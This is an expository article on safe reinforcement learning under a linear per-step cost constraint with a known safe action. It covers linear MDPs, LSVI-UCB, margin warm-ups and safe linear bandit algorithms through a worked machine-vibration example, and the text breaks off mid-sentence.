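# Reinforcement learning with a linear safety constraint on every action and a known safe action

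## The learning problem and what a per-step constraint demands

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn to act well in an unknown environment without doing harm while it learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, or learner, tries actions, observes the rewards, and comes to favour the actions that yield the most reward. It finds out that an action is bad by taking it, which is harmless in a simulated game but not in a vehicle or a power plant. Researchers therefore add a second signal, a cost, and set a limit on it. A strict form of the limit applies to every action, including the first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) studies this form and makes it tractable by assuming that costs are linear in features the learner knows and that the learner knows one safe action in every state in advance.

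### Episodes and features

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process. The learner acts for K episodes of H steps each. At step h it observes a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r_h(s,a) and incurs a cost c_h(s,a), both between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action. The learner knows which states and actions exist, but not the rewards, costs or transition probabilities.

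For example, a machine runs in three-hour shifts, so H = 3. Its state is cool or hot, and the action is a power setting x between 0 (idling) and 1 (full power). The reward is the output, which equals x. The cost is the average vibration, which is 0.1 + 0.6x when the machine is cool and 0.1 + 0.8x when it is hot. Power also produces heat, so the chance that the machine is cool in the next hour is 0.9 − 0.6x, which falls from 0.9 after idling to 0.3 after full power.

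The machine has infinitely many actions, yet a few numbers describe it completely. A feature map φ turns each state and action into a vector of d numbers. With d = 4, let φ be (1−x, x, 0, 0) in the cool state and (0, 0, 1−x, x) in the hot state. The cost is then the inner product of φ with the vector (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.9), and similar vectors yield the rewards and the transition probabilities. A linear MDP is any Markov decision process with this property. At each step h there are unknown vectors θ_h and γ_h and unknown measures μ_h over states such that

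r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩, c_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), γ_h⟩, P_h(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(s′)⟩.

Every problem with finitely many states and actions fits the definition if each state-action pair has its own coordinate, but then d equals the number of pairs and the model offers no advantage. The model is useful when d is much smaller. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following any fixed policy afterwards is linear in φ(s,a). The learner can therefore estimate d weights per step instead of one value per state and action. They concede that linear transitions may be a strong requirement in practice, and they prove that small departures from linearity add only a proportionate loss of reward. The assumption matters more for costs, because a departure from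 linearity also biases the estimates used to keep actions safe.

### The limit on each action

The per-step constraint is the requirement that

c_h(s,a) ≤ τ

for the state and action at every step h of every episode k, with high probability. The learner knows the threshold τ. A policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state and step, is safe if it obeys the limit in every state.

With a threshold of 0.5, a cool machine may run at up to two thirds of full power and a hot one at up to half. The learner starts without these limits and has only the information that idling, at a cost of 0.1, is safe. Without a known safe action, it could not guarantee that even its first action was safe. The safety margin, m, is the threshold minus the cost of the known safe action, which is 0.4 here. A tight variant of the example keeps the threshold at 0.5 but raises the cost of idling to 0.45,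 so m = 0.05. The costs at full power are unchanged, and the highest permitted settings fall to a fifth of full power for a cool machine and a ninth for a hot one.

Every state has a safe action, so the learner always has a permitted choice. In this basic setting, only actions can be unsafe, not states.

Regret measures how much reward the learner gives up while it learns. Write V*(s) for the expected total reward of the best safe policy in an episode that starts in state s, and V^k(s) for that of the policy the learner follows in episode k. With s_k as the first state of episode k,

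Regret(K) = Σ_k [V*(s_k) − V^k(s_k)].

Regret is measured against the best policy that satisfies the constraint, so it excludes reward that the constraint rules out. In the machine with margin 0.4, the best safe policy runs at the permitted maximum and earns about 1.84 in a shift that starts cool, whereas full power throughout would earn 3. A learner that always idles is safe but has regret of about 1.84 in every such shift, or about 18,400 over 10,000 shifts. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, so that the average regret per episode tends to zero.

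### What the guarantee covers

The words "with high probability" refer to the whole run. The user chooses a small failure probability δ, and the proof constructs a single event, covering all states, steps and episodes, on which every action the learner takes is within the limit. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) states its version with probability at least 1 − 3δ. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 episodes of three steps, the learner has at least a 97% chance of taking all 30,000 actions without a violation. A guarantee that allowed a separate 1% risk for each action would be far weaker, permitting about 300 violations. In the remaining runs, at most 3%, the theorem does not bound the number or size of violations.

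The constraint limits the expected cost c_h(s,a), but after each action the learner observes this value plus random noise of mean zero. Suppose the limit is 0.5, an action has an expected cost of 0.48, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. About 42% of the readings will exceed 0.5, even though the action satisfies the constraint. Similarly, a single reading of 0.45 does not establish that an action is safe. The guarantee therefore suits harms that an average describes well, such as wear or a typical dose. If one extreme outcome does the damage, the designer has to define the cost to account for it, for example as the probability of that outcome.

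Amani and colleagues also treat a randomised version, in which the limit applies to the average over the learner's random choice of action. In a hot machine, a coin toss between idling at 0.1 and full power at 0.9 meets the limit of 0.5 exactly, although half of the actions exceed it. The deterministic per-step constraint does not allow this.

### The difference from a budget

Most work on constrained Markov decision processes instead sets a budget for the expected total cost of an episode. For three steps with a limit of 0.5 each, the corresponding budget is 1.5. Suppose a shift starts with full power in a hot machine (cost 0.9), followed by an hour of idling (0.1) and then a sixth of full power in a cool machine (0.2). The total of 1.2 is within the budget, but the first action exceeds the per-step limit by 0.4. Meeting the per-step limit does guarantee meeting the budget, since three costs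 of at most 0.5 add up to at most 1.5.

Within an episode, steps that use little of the budget can offset steps that use a lot. Because the budget limits an expectation, episodes that happen to stay under it can also offset episodes that exceed it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) measures violations of a per-step limit by adding up only the excesses, so steps below the threshold do not offset steps above it.

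A per-step constraint is appropriate where one bad action does damage that later restraint cannot undo. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls such constraints potentially over-conservative and gives the example of a drone, which can tolerate a burst of high energy use but not an empty battery. A budget on the total is the correct description when harm accumulates in this way.

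A learner that starts from a known safe policy can now achieve zero violation of a budget. Kitamura and colleagues do this in every episode of a linear MDP, with regret of order √K. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) achieves zero violation for finite state spaces, even when losses change arbitrarily between episodes, and gives a lower bound that matches its regret up to logarithmic factors. Without a known safe policy, *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) bounds both regret and total violation by order K^(3/4) in linear MDPs, but its measure of violation lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it.

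### Estimation and exploration without a constraint

The first algorithms for the per-step problem build on LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), which Jin and colleagues designed for linear MDPs without constraints. Its main tool is regression, which is easiest to illustrate with the cost at one fixed step, although LSVI-UCB estimates only future rewards.

Suppose the learner has taken actions with features φ_1, φ_2, … and observed noisy costs z_1, z_2, …. Regularised least squares estimates the unknown vector γ by the vector ν that minimises

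Σ_j (z_j − ⟨φ_j, ν⟩)² + λ‖ν‖².

The penalty λ‖ν‖² makes the solution unique even when the data do not yet cover all directions of the feature space. The solution is γ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_j φ_j z_j, where the matrix Λ = λI + Σ_j φ_jφ_jᵀ measures how much data the learner has in each direction.

Around the estimate lies a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all ν with (ν − γ̂)ᵀΛ(ν − γ̂) ≤ β². It is narrow in directions with many observations and wide in the others. If the true γ lies inside, then the true cost of an action with feature φ differs from the estimated cost by at most

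β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

which is the confidence width. Jin and colleagues suggest reading 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as an effective number of samples n in the direction of φ, so that the width is β/√n. After 99 observations of a cool, idling machine, with λ = 1, the width for that action is β/10. For full power, which the learner has not tried, it is still β. Halving a width takes four times as much data.

The radius β has to be large enough for the ellipsoid to contain γ throughout the run. The textbook ellipsoid does not achieve this, because it presupposes features fixed in advance, and a learner picks its next action in the light of earlier noise. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) explains this failure and constructs ellipsoids that remain valid at all times at once. The earlier result on which the safety papers rely comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011),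 in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, and related work by the same group. For costs with noise level σ, Roknilamouki and colleagues take from it the radius

β = σ√(d log((2 + 2KH/λ)/δ)) + √(λd).

Amani and colleagues ran simulations with d = 5, σ = 0.01, λ = 1, δ = 0.01, H = 3 and K = 10,000. For these values the formula gives β ≈ 2.3, nearly all of it from the second term, which stems from the penalty and not from the noise. A confidence width of 0.4 then takes about 34 effective samples and a width of 0.05 about 2,160. (In the simulations themselves they treated β as a tuning parameter.)

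LSVI-UCB applies the same regression to future reward. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step to the first. At step h it regresses, on the features of past actions, the reward received plus the highest estimated value available in the state that followed. With w_h as the resulting weights, its estimate of an action's value is

Q_h(s,a) = min{⟨φ(s,a), w_h⟩ + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s,a)), H}.

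The second term inside the braces is the exploration bonus. It equals the confidence width, so adding it gives each action the highest value consistent with the data. At each step of the episode, the learner takes the action with the highest Q_h. It loses no reward if that action is as good as its estimated value. Otherwise, it collects data in a direction where they were scarce, which shrinks the bonus.

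The radius β must be larger for values, of order dH up to logarithms. The regression targets contain value estimates the learner computed from the same data, so a bound for one fixed value function is not enough. Jin and colleagues prove a bound for all value functions the algorithm could produce. Its size depends on the covering number of that class, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to a given accuracy.

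The regret bound follows in a few steps. Working backwards from step H, Jin and colleagues show that Q_h is never below the true optimal value, with high probability. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the gap between the learner's optimistic estimate and what its policy really earns. That gap is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the path taken, plus random terms that largely cancel. Over K episodes the square roots √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) add up to no more than order H√(dK), because each new observation enlarges Λ_h and there are only d directions in which to be surprised. Multiplying by β, of order dH, gives regret of order

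√(d³H⁴K)

up to logarithms. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears in the bound.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) introduced LSVI-UCB++, which improves on LSVI-UCB for the unconstrained problem. Its regret of order d√(H³K) matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It also had lower regret than LSVI-UCB on randomly generated linear MDPs in the experiments of *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). LSVI-UCB's bound is still the baseline for measuring how much the safety constraint increases regret, because the safety algorithms of 2021 and 2025 extend LSVI-UCB.

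LSVI-UCB does not use costs to choose actions. In the first episode all its weights are zero, so only the bonus can make one action score higher than another. The features of idling and full power have the same length, so both actions get the same bonus. When the machine is hot, the algorithm therefore does not favor idling, which costs 0.1, over full power, which costs 0.9.

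## Supplying a safe action for every state

Adding cost estimates to LSVI-UCB would not make its first episode safe, since the learner has no data yet. Amani and colleagues address this by supplying a safe action a0(s) for every state s. They assume that its cost is strictly below τ at every step and that the learner knows this cost exactly. Weaker assumptions are easier for the designer to meet, but the learner usually has to wait longer before it can try anything else.

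### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

Suppose a learner must keep a machine's vibration at or below 0.5, and the machine is one of two types. At power setting x, where 1 is full power, the first type vibrates at 0.1 + 0.9x and the second at 1 − 0.9x. The first is safe only at settings up to 4/9 and the second only at settings from 5/9 upwards, so no setting is safe on both. A learner that cannot tell which type it has must choose its first setting with the same probabilities on both. The probabilities of choosing at most 4/9 and at least 5/9 add up to at most 1, so any algorithm breaks the limit with probability at least one half on at least one type, even though both have many safe settings. If the learner knows that idling (x = 0) produces a vibration of 0.1, it can rule out the second type and start safely.

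Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, also call a known safe start necessary, because without one a learner could not avoid unsafe states and actions in the first episode. They offer this as a remark and do not prove it. Their formal result, Theorem 3, is a lower bound on regret, and it presupposes a safe start. Let m be the safety margin, minus an allowance for costs that depend on the next state. According to the theorem, every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

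max{dH√K/(16√2), H/(24m²)}

on some problem, provided that K is at least 32 times this bound. The theorem would thus rule out a safe algorithm whose regret stays below H/(24m²) on every problem. It does not address what happens when the learner has no safe action. With the machine's values of d = 4, H = 3 and K = 10,000, the first term is about 53. The second is 0.8 for a margin of 0.4 and 50 for a margin of 0.05, so even the tight variant does not raise the bound.

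The term in m comes from two problems in which the first action of an episode fixes the costs and rewards of all later steps. The problems differ in the cost of one action, which is m above the threshold in problem A and m below it in problem B. This action gives a reward of 1/2 per step, while the best action that is safe in both problems gives 1/8. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, a learner needs at least 1/(4m²) observations of the action whose cost differs to tell the problems apart, or 100 for m = 0.05.

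The proof then counts these observations as lost reward in problem A, which is doubtful. The disputed action is unsafe in A, so a safe algorithm can hardly ever take it. It also earns more than the best safe action there, so taking it adds nothing to regret. A learner that avoids the disputed action cannot distinguish the two problems, and in B it loses 3/8 in reward at every step. The construction therefore illustrates a different obstacle, a good action that safe experiments give no information about.

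### Where the prior knowledge can come from

A safe action with a known cost is the most convenient starting point. Amani and colleagues suggest the strategy a company already follows, or a cost-neutral action that may earn little but stays far from the threshold. For the machine, the safe action could be idling, with the vibration taken from the manufacturer's test report. The low reward of idling does not matter much, because the learner only uses idling as a base for exploration.

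A known cost also certifies more than one action. Costs are linear and never exceed 1, so a hot machine at setting x costs at most 0.1(1−x) + x. This is within the limit for every x up to 4/9, before the learner has collected any data. In the tight variant, where idling costs 0.45, the same calculation certifies settings up to 1/11. (Amani and colleagues' algorithm does not use the upper limit of 1 in this way and relies on its confidence ellipsoid instead.)

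Often the designer knows that an action is safe but doesn't know its safety margin. For example, operators may have idled a machine for years without damage but never measured its vibration. Assuming only that the action is safe is easier to justify than also assuming a known margin, but the learner then has to measure the margin.

Third, the designer may know a set of safe features. Suppose the designer can bound the length of the unknown cost vector, ‖γ‖ ≤ S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an action with feature φ costs at most S‖φ‖, so every feature in the ball of radius τ/S around the origin is safe. This works for actions that the learner can scale down to zero, such as a dose or a force, and some algorithms for the one-step problem begin by exploring such a set. It doesn't work for the machine, because none of its settings, including idling, has a feature in the ball. Amani and colleagues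 assume S = √d, which is 2 for d = 4, so the ball has radius 0.25, while the features of the machine's settings all have length at least 0.71.

Linearity offers another way to obtain a safe set. Any weighted average of safe features is also safe, because its cost is the same weighted average of their costs. For example, if the feature for idling a lukewarm machine is halfway between the features for idling a cool one and a hot one, its cost is halfway between theirs. In a large state space, the designer can therefore certify safe actions in a few reference states. Actions in other states are then also certified if their features are weighted averages of the certified ones.

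Finally, the designer may have a baseline policy, such as an existing controller. Shi and colleagues assume a known set of safe routes through the states and the exact cost of one transition at each step. They suggest existing strategies or low-reward trials as sources. A controller has the advantage of having already been run, but its record covers only the states it visited. If the learner tries a new action and reaches an unfamiliar state, the record may not show what is safe there.

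The baseline must also satisfy the constraint on every action. A policy that only meets a limit on the total across steps, such as the known safe policy of Kitamura and colleagues, may not supply a safe action at each step, because steps well below the per-step limit can offset steps above it.

### Measuring an unknown margin

For a safe action of unknown cost, Amani and colleagues propose a warm-up. In a given state and at a given step, the learner takes only the safe action and computes the average observed cost ĉ after each play. It stops after the first number of plays k for which

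ĉ + 6√(log K / k) ≤ τ.

With probability at least 1 − 2/K, the average stays within 2√(log K / k) of the true cost c0 for every k up to K. When this holds, stopping implies c0 + 4√(log K / k) ≤ τ, so the learner has made at least 16 log K / m² plays. The warm-up ends by 64 log K / m² plays, because the left-hand side of the stopping rule is then at most c0 + 8√(log K / k) ≤ τ. When it stops after k plays, the learner estimates the margin m as 4√(log K / k), which is between m/2 and m.

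With K = 10,000, the warm-up takes about 921 to 3,684 plays for m = 0.4 and about 59,000 to 236,000 for m = 0.05. A given step occurs only once per episode, so the learner can make at most 10,000 of these plays. In the tight variant (m = 0.05), it would therefore idle in the warm-up for the whole run.

These counts assume a noise level of 1, equal to the entire range of possible costs. The width of the confidence interval is proportional to the noise level σ, and the counts are proportional to σ². With σ = 0.1, the warm-up takes about 9 to 37 plays for the wide margin and 590 to 2,360 for the tight one, so it fits into the run in both cases. A designer who can bound the noise should use that bound in the stopping rule.

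The learner has to repeat the warm-up for every combination of state and step. If each shift starts with a cool machine, there are five combinations, because the machine can be cool or hot in the second and third hours. Measuring the hot state takes many more shifts than plays, because the machine is hot with probability 0.1 after an hour of idling. If the machine idled in the preceding hour, 921 plays in the hot state would take about 9,200 shifts. The wait shortens once the learner has measured the cool state and can run the machine at higher power.

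Larger state spaces cause two problems. The failure probability of 2/K applies to one state and step, so with 5,000 combinations of state and step and K = 10,000, the total failure probability can reach 1. A stricter interval fixes this but requires roughly 46% more plays for each combination. The second problem, the number of combinations, is harder to deal with. In a continuous state space, the learner may never see the same state twice, and a warm-up that treats each state separately never ends. Since the costs of all safe actions at one step depend on the same vector γ_h, the learner could instead estimate them together by regression, but Amani and colleagues do not work out this version.

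Their regret bound also excludes the warm-up. The theorem assumes that the costs of the safe actions are known, and the appendix on unknown costs gives the number of plays but no regret bound. For the machine with margin 0.4 and noise level 1, idling through the warm-up in the cool state alone loses between about 1,700 and 6,900 units of output, compared with 18,400 for idling throughout. In general, the additional regret is at most the number of combinations times 64H log K / m². Because this grows only logarithmically with K, it eventually becomes negligible next to √K in a small problem with a fixed margin. But it is proportional to the number of states, a dependence that the linear model was meant to avoid.

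### Subtracting the cost of the safe action

Once the learner knows the cost of a safe action, it can measure all other costs from there. Define the excess cost of an action as its cost minus that of the safe action in the same state:

c_h(s,a) − c_h(s,a0(s)) = ⟨φ(s,a) − φ(s,a0(s)), γ_h⟩.

The excess cost is linear in the difference between the two features. For the safe action, the difference and the excess cost are both zero. The constraint now requires the excess cost to be at most m. The learner can subtract the known safe cost from each observation without changing the noise, so regression works as before.

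In the machine with margin 0.4, the excess cost is 0.6x when cool and 0.8x when hot, and the threshold is 0.4 in both states. This gives the same limits on x as before, two thirds when cool and one half when hot. If the margin varies between states or steps, so does the new threshold.

Dividing everything by m sets the threshold to 1 and the noise level to σ/m. A noise level of 0.1 then becomes 0.25 for the wide margin and 2 for the tight one. The number of observations needed grows with the square of the noise level, so the tight margin needs 64 times as many as the wide one, which is also the ratio between the two warm-ups.

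Amani and colleagues use a related method that splits every feature in each state into a part along the safe action's feature and a part perpendicular to it. The safe action's known cost determines the cost of the parallel part, so the learner only has to estimate the cost of the perpendicular part. This requires a separate regression for each state, whereas subtraction allows a single regression for each step.

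In both methods, the learner learns nothing about the excess cost of any other action by repeating a safe action of known cost, because the feature difference and its perpendicular part are both zero.

### When the assumption fails

A margin near zero keeps the learner safe but stuck with the known safe action. If the margin is exactly zero, the warm-up can end only through a statistical error. Any new action must then have an excess cost of zero or less, and the learner cannot test this without risking a violation. Small margins also arise in ordinary problems. In one experiment by Amani and colleagues, a learner crosses a map of 100 squares, with one safe move supplied for each square. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and to each side with probability 0.05. The cost is the probability of entering a dangerous square, and the threshold is 0.1. A move towards a harmless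 square has a margin of 0.05 if there is danger on one side and zero if there is danger on both.

Supplying an unsafe action as the safe one does more damage. Suppose wear has raised the safety cost of idling a hot machine from 0.1 to 0.6, but the learner still uses 0.1. Amani and colleagues' algorithm uses the stated cost in its safety test, so idling passes regardless of the readings. The false value also distorts the estimates for other settings. With the warm-up, the average measured cost settles near 0.6, so the stopping condition is not met and the learner keeps idling, breaking the limit each time.

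A designer can add an alarm that sounds when the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds the threshold. At a noise level of 0.1, it would detect this fault within about 150 plays, with high probability. All of those plays would still violate the constraint, so an alarm cannot replace a check before the run.

Shi and colleagues call a state unsafe if every action available there can break the limit. Some problems may have such states. If every setting of a hot machine exceeded the limit of 0.5, a learner could comply only by keeping the machine cool. But even an idling machine becomes hot with probability 0.1, so a violation would be practically certain over 10,000 shifts. Where the dynamics allow a learner to avoid unsafe states, it has to check both whether an action stays within the limit and where it may lead, as Shi and colleagues' algorithm does.

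## Exploring in the one-step case: safe linear bandits

When every episode has one step and starts in the same state, an action affects only its own reward and cost. Such a problem is a bandit, or a linear bandit if rewards are linear in known features. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses an action with feature φ, which has expected reward ⟨φ, θ⟩ and expected cost ⟨φ, γ⟩. The cost must not exceed τ.

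In the running example, a shift now lasts one hour and starts with a cool machine. The feature vector needs only two coordinates, φ = (1−x, x). The best safe setting is two thirds of full power, where the vibration is exactly 0.5. A learner that always idles loses 2/3 of a unit of output per round.

The obvious algorithm applies the rule of LSVI-UCB inside the estimated safe set, which contains the actions whose estimated cost plus confidence width is at most τ. This satisfies the constraint, but the regret proof for the unconstrained case breaks down. That proof splits the regret of a round into two parts:

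(best safe reward − optimistic estimate of the chosen action) + (optimistic estimate − true reward of the chosen action).

The bonuses bound the second part, as before. Without a constraint, the first part is never positive, because the best action is always among the candidates. With a constraint, the best action may be missing from the estimated safe set, and the optimistic estimates of all remaining actions may be below its expected reward. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) calls the first part the regret of safety. Algorithms for safe linear bandits differ mainly in how they control it.

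### Exploring a known safe set first

The 2019 algorithm, Safe-LUCB, explores first and optimises later. It solves a slightly different problem, in which one unknown vector θ determines both reward and cost. An action is safe if ⟨Bφ, θ⟩ ≤ c, where the learner knows the matrix B and the limit c. The learner observes noisy rewards but never the cost. (The paper uses losses to minimise instead of rewards, which only changes the sign.) The machine would fit this problem if it had no vibration sensor and the operator had to infer vibration from output using a known formula. Amani and colleagues have in mind systems such as power grids, where an operator manages demand without knowing exactly how customers will respond, and the grid's operating limits depend on that response.

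If θ has length at most S, every action with ‖Bφ‖ ≤ c/S is safe. For the first T′ rounds, the learner picks at random from these actions. This produces data in every direction of the feature space, so with high probability all confidence widths shrink at least as fast as 1/√T′. In the remaining rounds, the learner estimates θ by regularised least squares, forms the estimated safe set and takes the action in it with the highest optimistic reward.

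The right value of T′ depends on how far the best safe action φ* stays below the limit. The paper calls this distance the safety gap,

Δ = c − ⟨Bφ*, θ⟩.

The gap Δ between the limit c and the cost of φ* differs from the safety margin m, which is defined for the known safe action. If Δ is positive, the estimated safe set contains φ* once the confidence width of φ* is at most Δ/2, because its estimated cost plus the width then cannot exceed c. From that point on, the regret of safety is zero. Reaching this width takes a number of rounds proportional to log(T)/Δ², and the total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

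If Δ is zero, no amount of exploration guarantees that the set contains φ*, because any positive width can push the upper estimate above c. The learner has to settle for a nearby action and loses about 1/√T′ per round. With the loss during exploration, the total is about

T′ + T/√T′,

which is smallest, up to constants, when T′ is T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the learner loses about 464 while exploring and another 464 afterwards, whereas √T is only 100.

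The gap Δ is normally zero when the constraint matters. Safe-LUCB assumes a convex action set. If Δ were positive and some other action, safe or not, earned more than φ*, a small step from φ* towards that action would stay in the action set, remain within the limit and earn more, so φ* would not be the best safe action. A positive gap therefore means that the constraint excludes no better action. For the machine with threshold 0.5, the gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the gap would be 0.1, but only because full power, at a cost of 0.7, would then be allowed. If the action set is instead a finite list, a constraint can exclude a better action and still leave a positive gap.

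The learner must also know Δ, or at least a positive lower bound on it, to choose T′. A variant called GSLUCB recalculates a lower bound after each exploratory round and stops exploring as soon as the bound permits. Amani and colleagues tested it on 20 random problems, each with 15 actions in four dimensions. On average, it clearly outperformed Safe-LUCB run with Δ assumed to be 0 and came close to Safe-LUCB run with the true Δ. They do not prove a separate regret bound for GSLUCB.

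In another of their experiments, on a two-dimensional problem with 100,000 rounds, 1,054 exploratory rounds were enough for the estimated safe set to contain the best action. Without them, the set still lacked the best action after 50,000 rounds, even though that action was far below the limit. The learner was optimistic about reward, so it chose the most promising actions in its current set, but these did not provide the observations that would have enlarged the set.

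### Enlarging the reward bonus

A larger bonus can make the learner collect those observations without a separate phase. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, use this idea in an algorithm called OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit). Reward and cost now have separate unknown vectors, and the learner observes both after each action. It also knows a safe action and its cost. OPLB multiplies the exploration bonus for reward by a factor

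α = 1 + 2/m

and leaves the confidence width for cost unchanged.

The factor comes from comparing the best safe action with a mixture of that action and the known safe action. Let w be the confidence width of the best safe action's cost. The action's estimated cost plus w is at most τ + 2w. If the learner gives it weight m/(m+2w) in the mixture, the mixture is certain to pass the safety test. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mixture earns at most 2w/(m+2w) less than the best safe action.

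The enlarged bonus must make up for this loss. One unit of the bonus covers the error in the reward estimate. The other α − 1 units add at least (α−1)·w·m/(m+2w) to the mixture's estimate, because an action's reward width is at least as large as its cost width. This equals the largest possible loss when α = 1 + 2/m, so the optimistic estimate of the mixture is then at least the true reward of the best action. The learner chooses an action whose optimistic estimate is at least as high, so the regret of safety is never positive, even if the best action lies exactly on the limit.

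If w = 0.2 at the best setting for the machine with margin 0.4, the mixture gives that setting a weight of one half, which means running at a third of full power and losing a third of a unit of output. The factor is 6, so the surplus bonus is at least 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which exceeds the loss. Both the loss and the bonus shrink as data accumulate and w falls.

The larger bonus also keeps the learner trying poor actions for longer. The regret bound is of order d√T/m up to logarithms, and α rises from 6 to 41 in the tight variant, where m = 0.05. The theorem gives explicit constants, so we can calculate when it guarantees a better result than idling permanently. For a noise level of 0.1, with λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and unknown vectors of length at most 1, the guarantee takes effect after about 42,000 rounds with the wide margin and about 25 million with the tight one. The bound covers the worst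 case, so the actual regret may be much lower.

However, OPLB does not satisfy the per-step constraint. It chooses a probability distribution over actions and limits only the distribution's average cost, as in the randomised version of the constraint, so individual actions can exceed the limit. Because the learner can always randomise between two actions, the mixture in the proof is available for any action set.

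For K separate actions without shared features, Pacchiano and colleagues simplify the algorithm to solving a small linear program in each round, which always has a solution that mixes at most two actions. The regret is of order √(KT)/m. They tested this version with four actions, the first of which was the known safe one. The mean rewards were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the mean costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Over ten runs per setting, the policies met the limit on average cost and approached the best reward. Regret grew when they lowered the threshold, which also reduced the margin. They did not test the linear algorithm, which is harder to compute.

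### Applying the bonus to individual actions

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) returns to a limit on every action and adapts the method to it. Its algorithm, LC-LUCB, takes a single action from the estimated safe set instead of a random mixture. The proof still uses the mixture, so the mixture must itself be an available action. The paper therefore assumes that the action set is star-convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from the safe action to every other action. The machine meets this condition because it can run at any setting between idling and full power. If the actions were unrelated, the learner could not use the safe action to estimate the cost of the others, and could not try any of them without risking a violation.

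The paper also allows the action set to change from round to round, as long as the same known safe action stays available. In its example, a recommendation service sees a different customer each round and can offer different items. The reward is a click, and the cost reflects a lower chance that the customer returns.

A better safe action reduces the bonus that the learner needs. If it earns r0 per round, the mixture loses at most a share of 1 − r0 instead of a share of the full reward range. The factor becomes

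α = 1 + 2(1−r0)/m,

and the regret is of order (1 + (1−r0)/m)·d√T. For an existing strategy with a reward of 0.6 and a margin of 0.05, the factor falls from 41 to 17. Idling earns nothing, so the machine doesn't benefit. (One sentence in the paper states that a smaller ratio of 1 − r0 to m makes learning harder, but the bound implies the opposite.)

LC-LUCB is also easy to compute if the action set consists of finitely many line segments from the safe action. The optimistic reward is convex along each segment, so its maximum over the certified part is at one of that part's two ends. The learner only has to compare the safe action with the farthest certified point on each segment.

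The machine has a single segment, so in each round it either idles or runs at the highest certified setting. With the noise level and other values used above, it idles for about four rounds, because idling has the larger bonus at first, and then moves to about 0.35 of full power. Each round at the highest certified setting improves the cost estimate in the direction that determines the certified limit, which rises over time towards two thirds.

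An enlarged bonus does not automatically solve the problem for which Amani and colleagues designed Safe-LUCB. In that problem, an action's reward depends on φ and its cost on Bφ, which may point in a different direction. The bonus is large where the learner has little data about φ, but certifying that an action is safe requires data about Bφ. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore claim the √T rate for that problem only in special cases, such as a convex action set with B equal to the identity matrix.

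The method extends to several constraints and to nonlinear functions. With several constraints on K separate actions, the smallest margin determines the regret bound. For nonlinear rewards and costs, Pacchiano and colleagues replace the dimension d with the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations a learner may need before it can predict the remaining values of a function. Like OPLB, that version limits the average cost of a policy.

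### Sampling a reward vector at random

Thompson sampling explores by adding random noise to the estimate instead of a bonus. In each round, the learner draws a vector

θ̃ = θ̂ + βΛ^(−1/2)η,

where η is random noise. The draw varies most in directions with few observations. The learner then takes the action in the estimated safe set that would earn the most if θ̃ were the true reward vector. The safety test itself involves no sampling and uses the full confidence ellipsoid as before.

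The main advantage of a random draw over a bonus is computational, because the learner maximises a linear function, while a bonus leads to a problem that can be intractable even for a convex action set. The disadvantage is that the draw is not optimistic in every round. The proofs show that it is optimistic with at least a constant probability, which is enough to bound the regret but requires a wider spread. The wider spread multiplies the regret bound by √d.

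Moradipari, Amani and others first combined Thompson sampling with a cost limit on every action in a 2019 preprint. According to Pacchiano and colleagues, its regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T/τ. The safe action is the zero vector, which has zero cost, so the margin is τ and the bound depends on it in the same way as OPLB's. The action set must be convex, stay the same in every round and contain a ball around the zero vector. Subtracting the feature of idling from all others would make idling the zero vector, but the machine would still not qualify, because its other settings all lie on one side of idling and the set therefore contains no ball around it.

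### Mixing exploration into a baseline

A designer may want to prevent low rewards instead of high costs. In a clinical trial, for example, an experimental combination of treatments should not be much worse for any patient than the best established one. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires that the expected reward of every action be at least b. The learner observes only rewards and is given a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b0, where b0 > b.

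Their algorithm, SEGE, explores by playing

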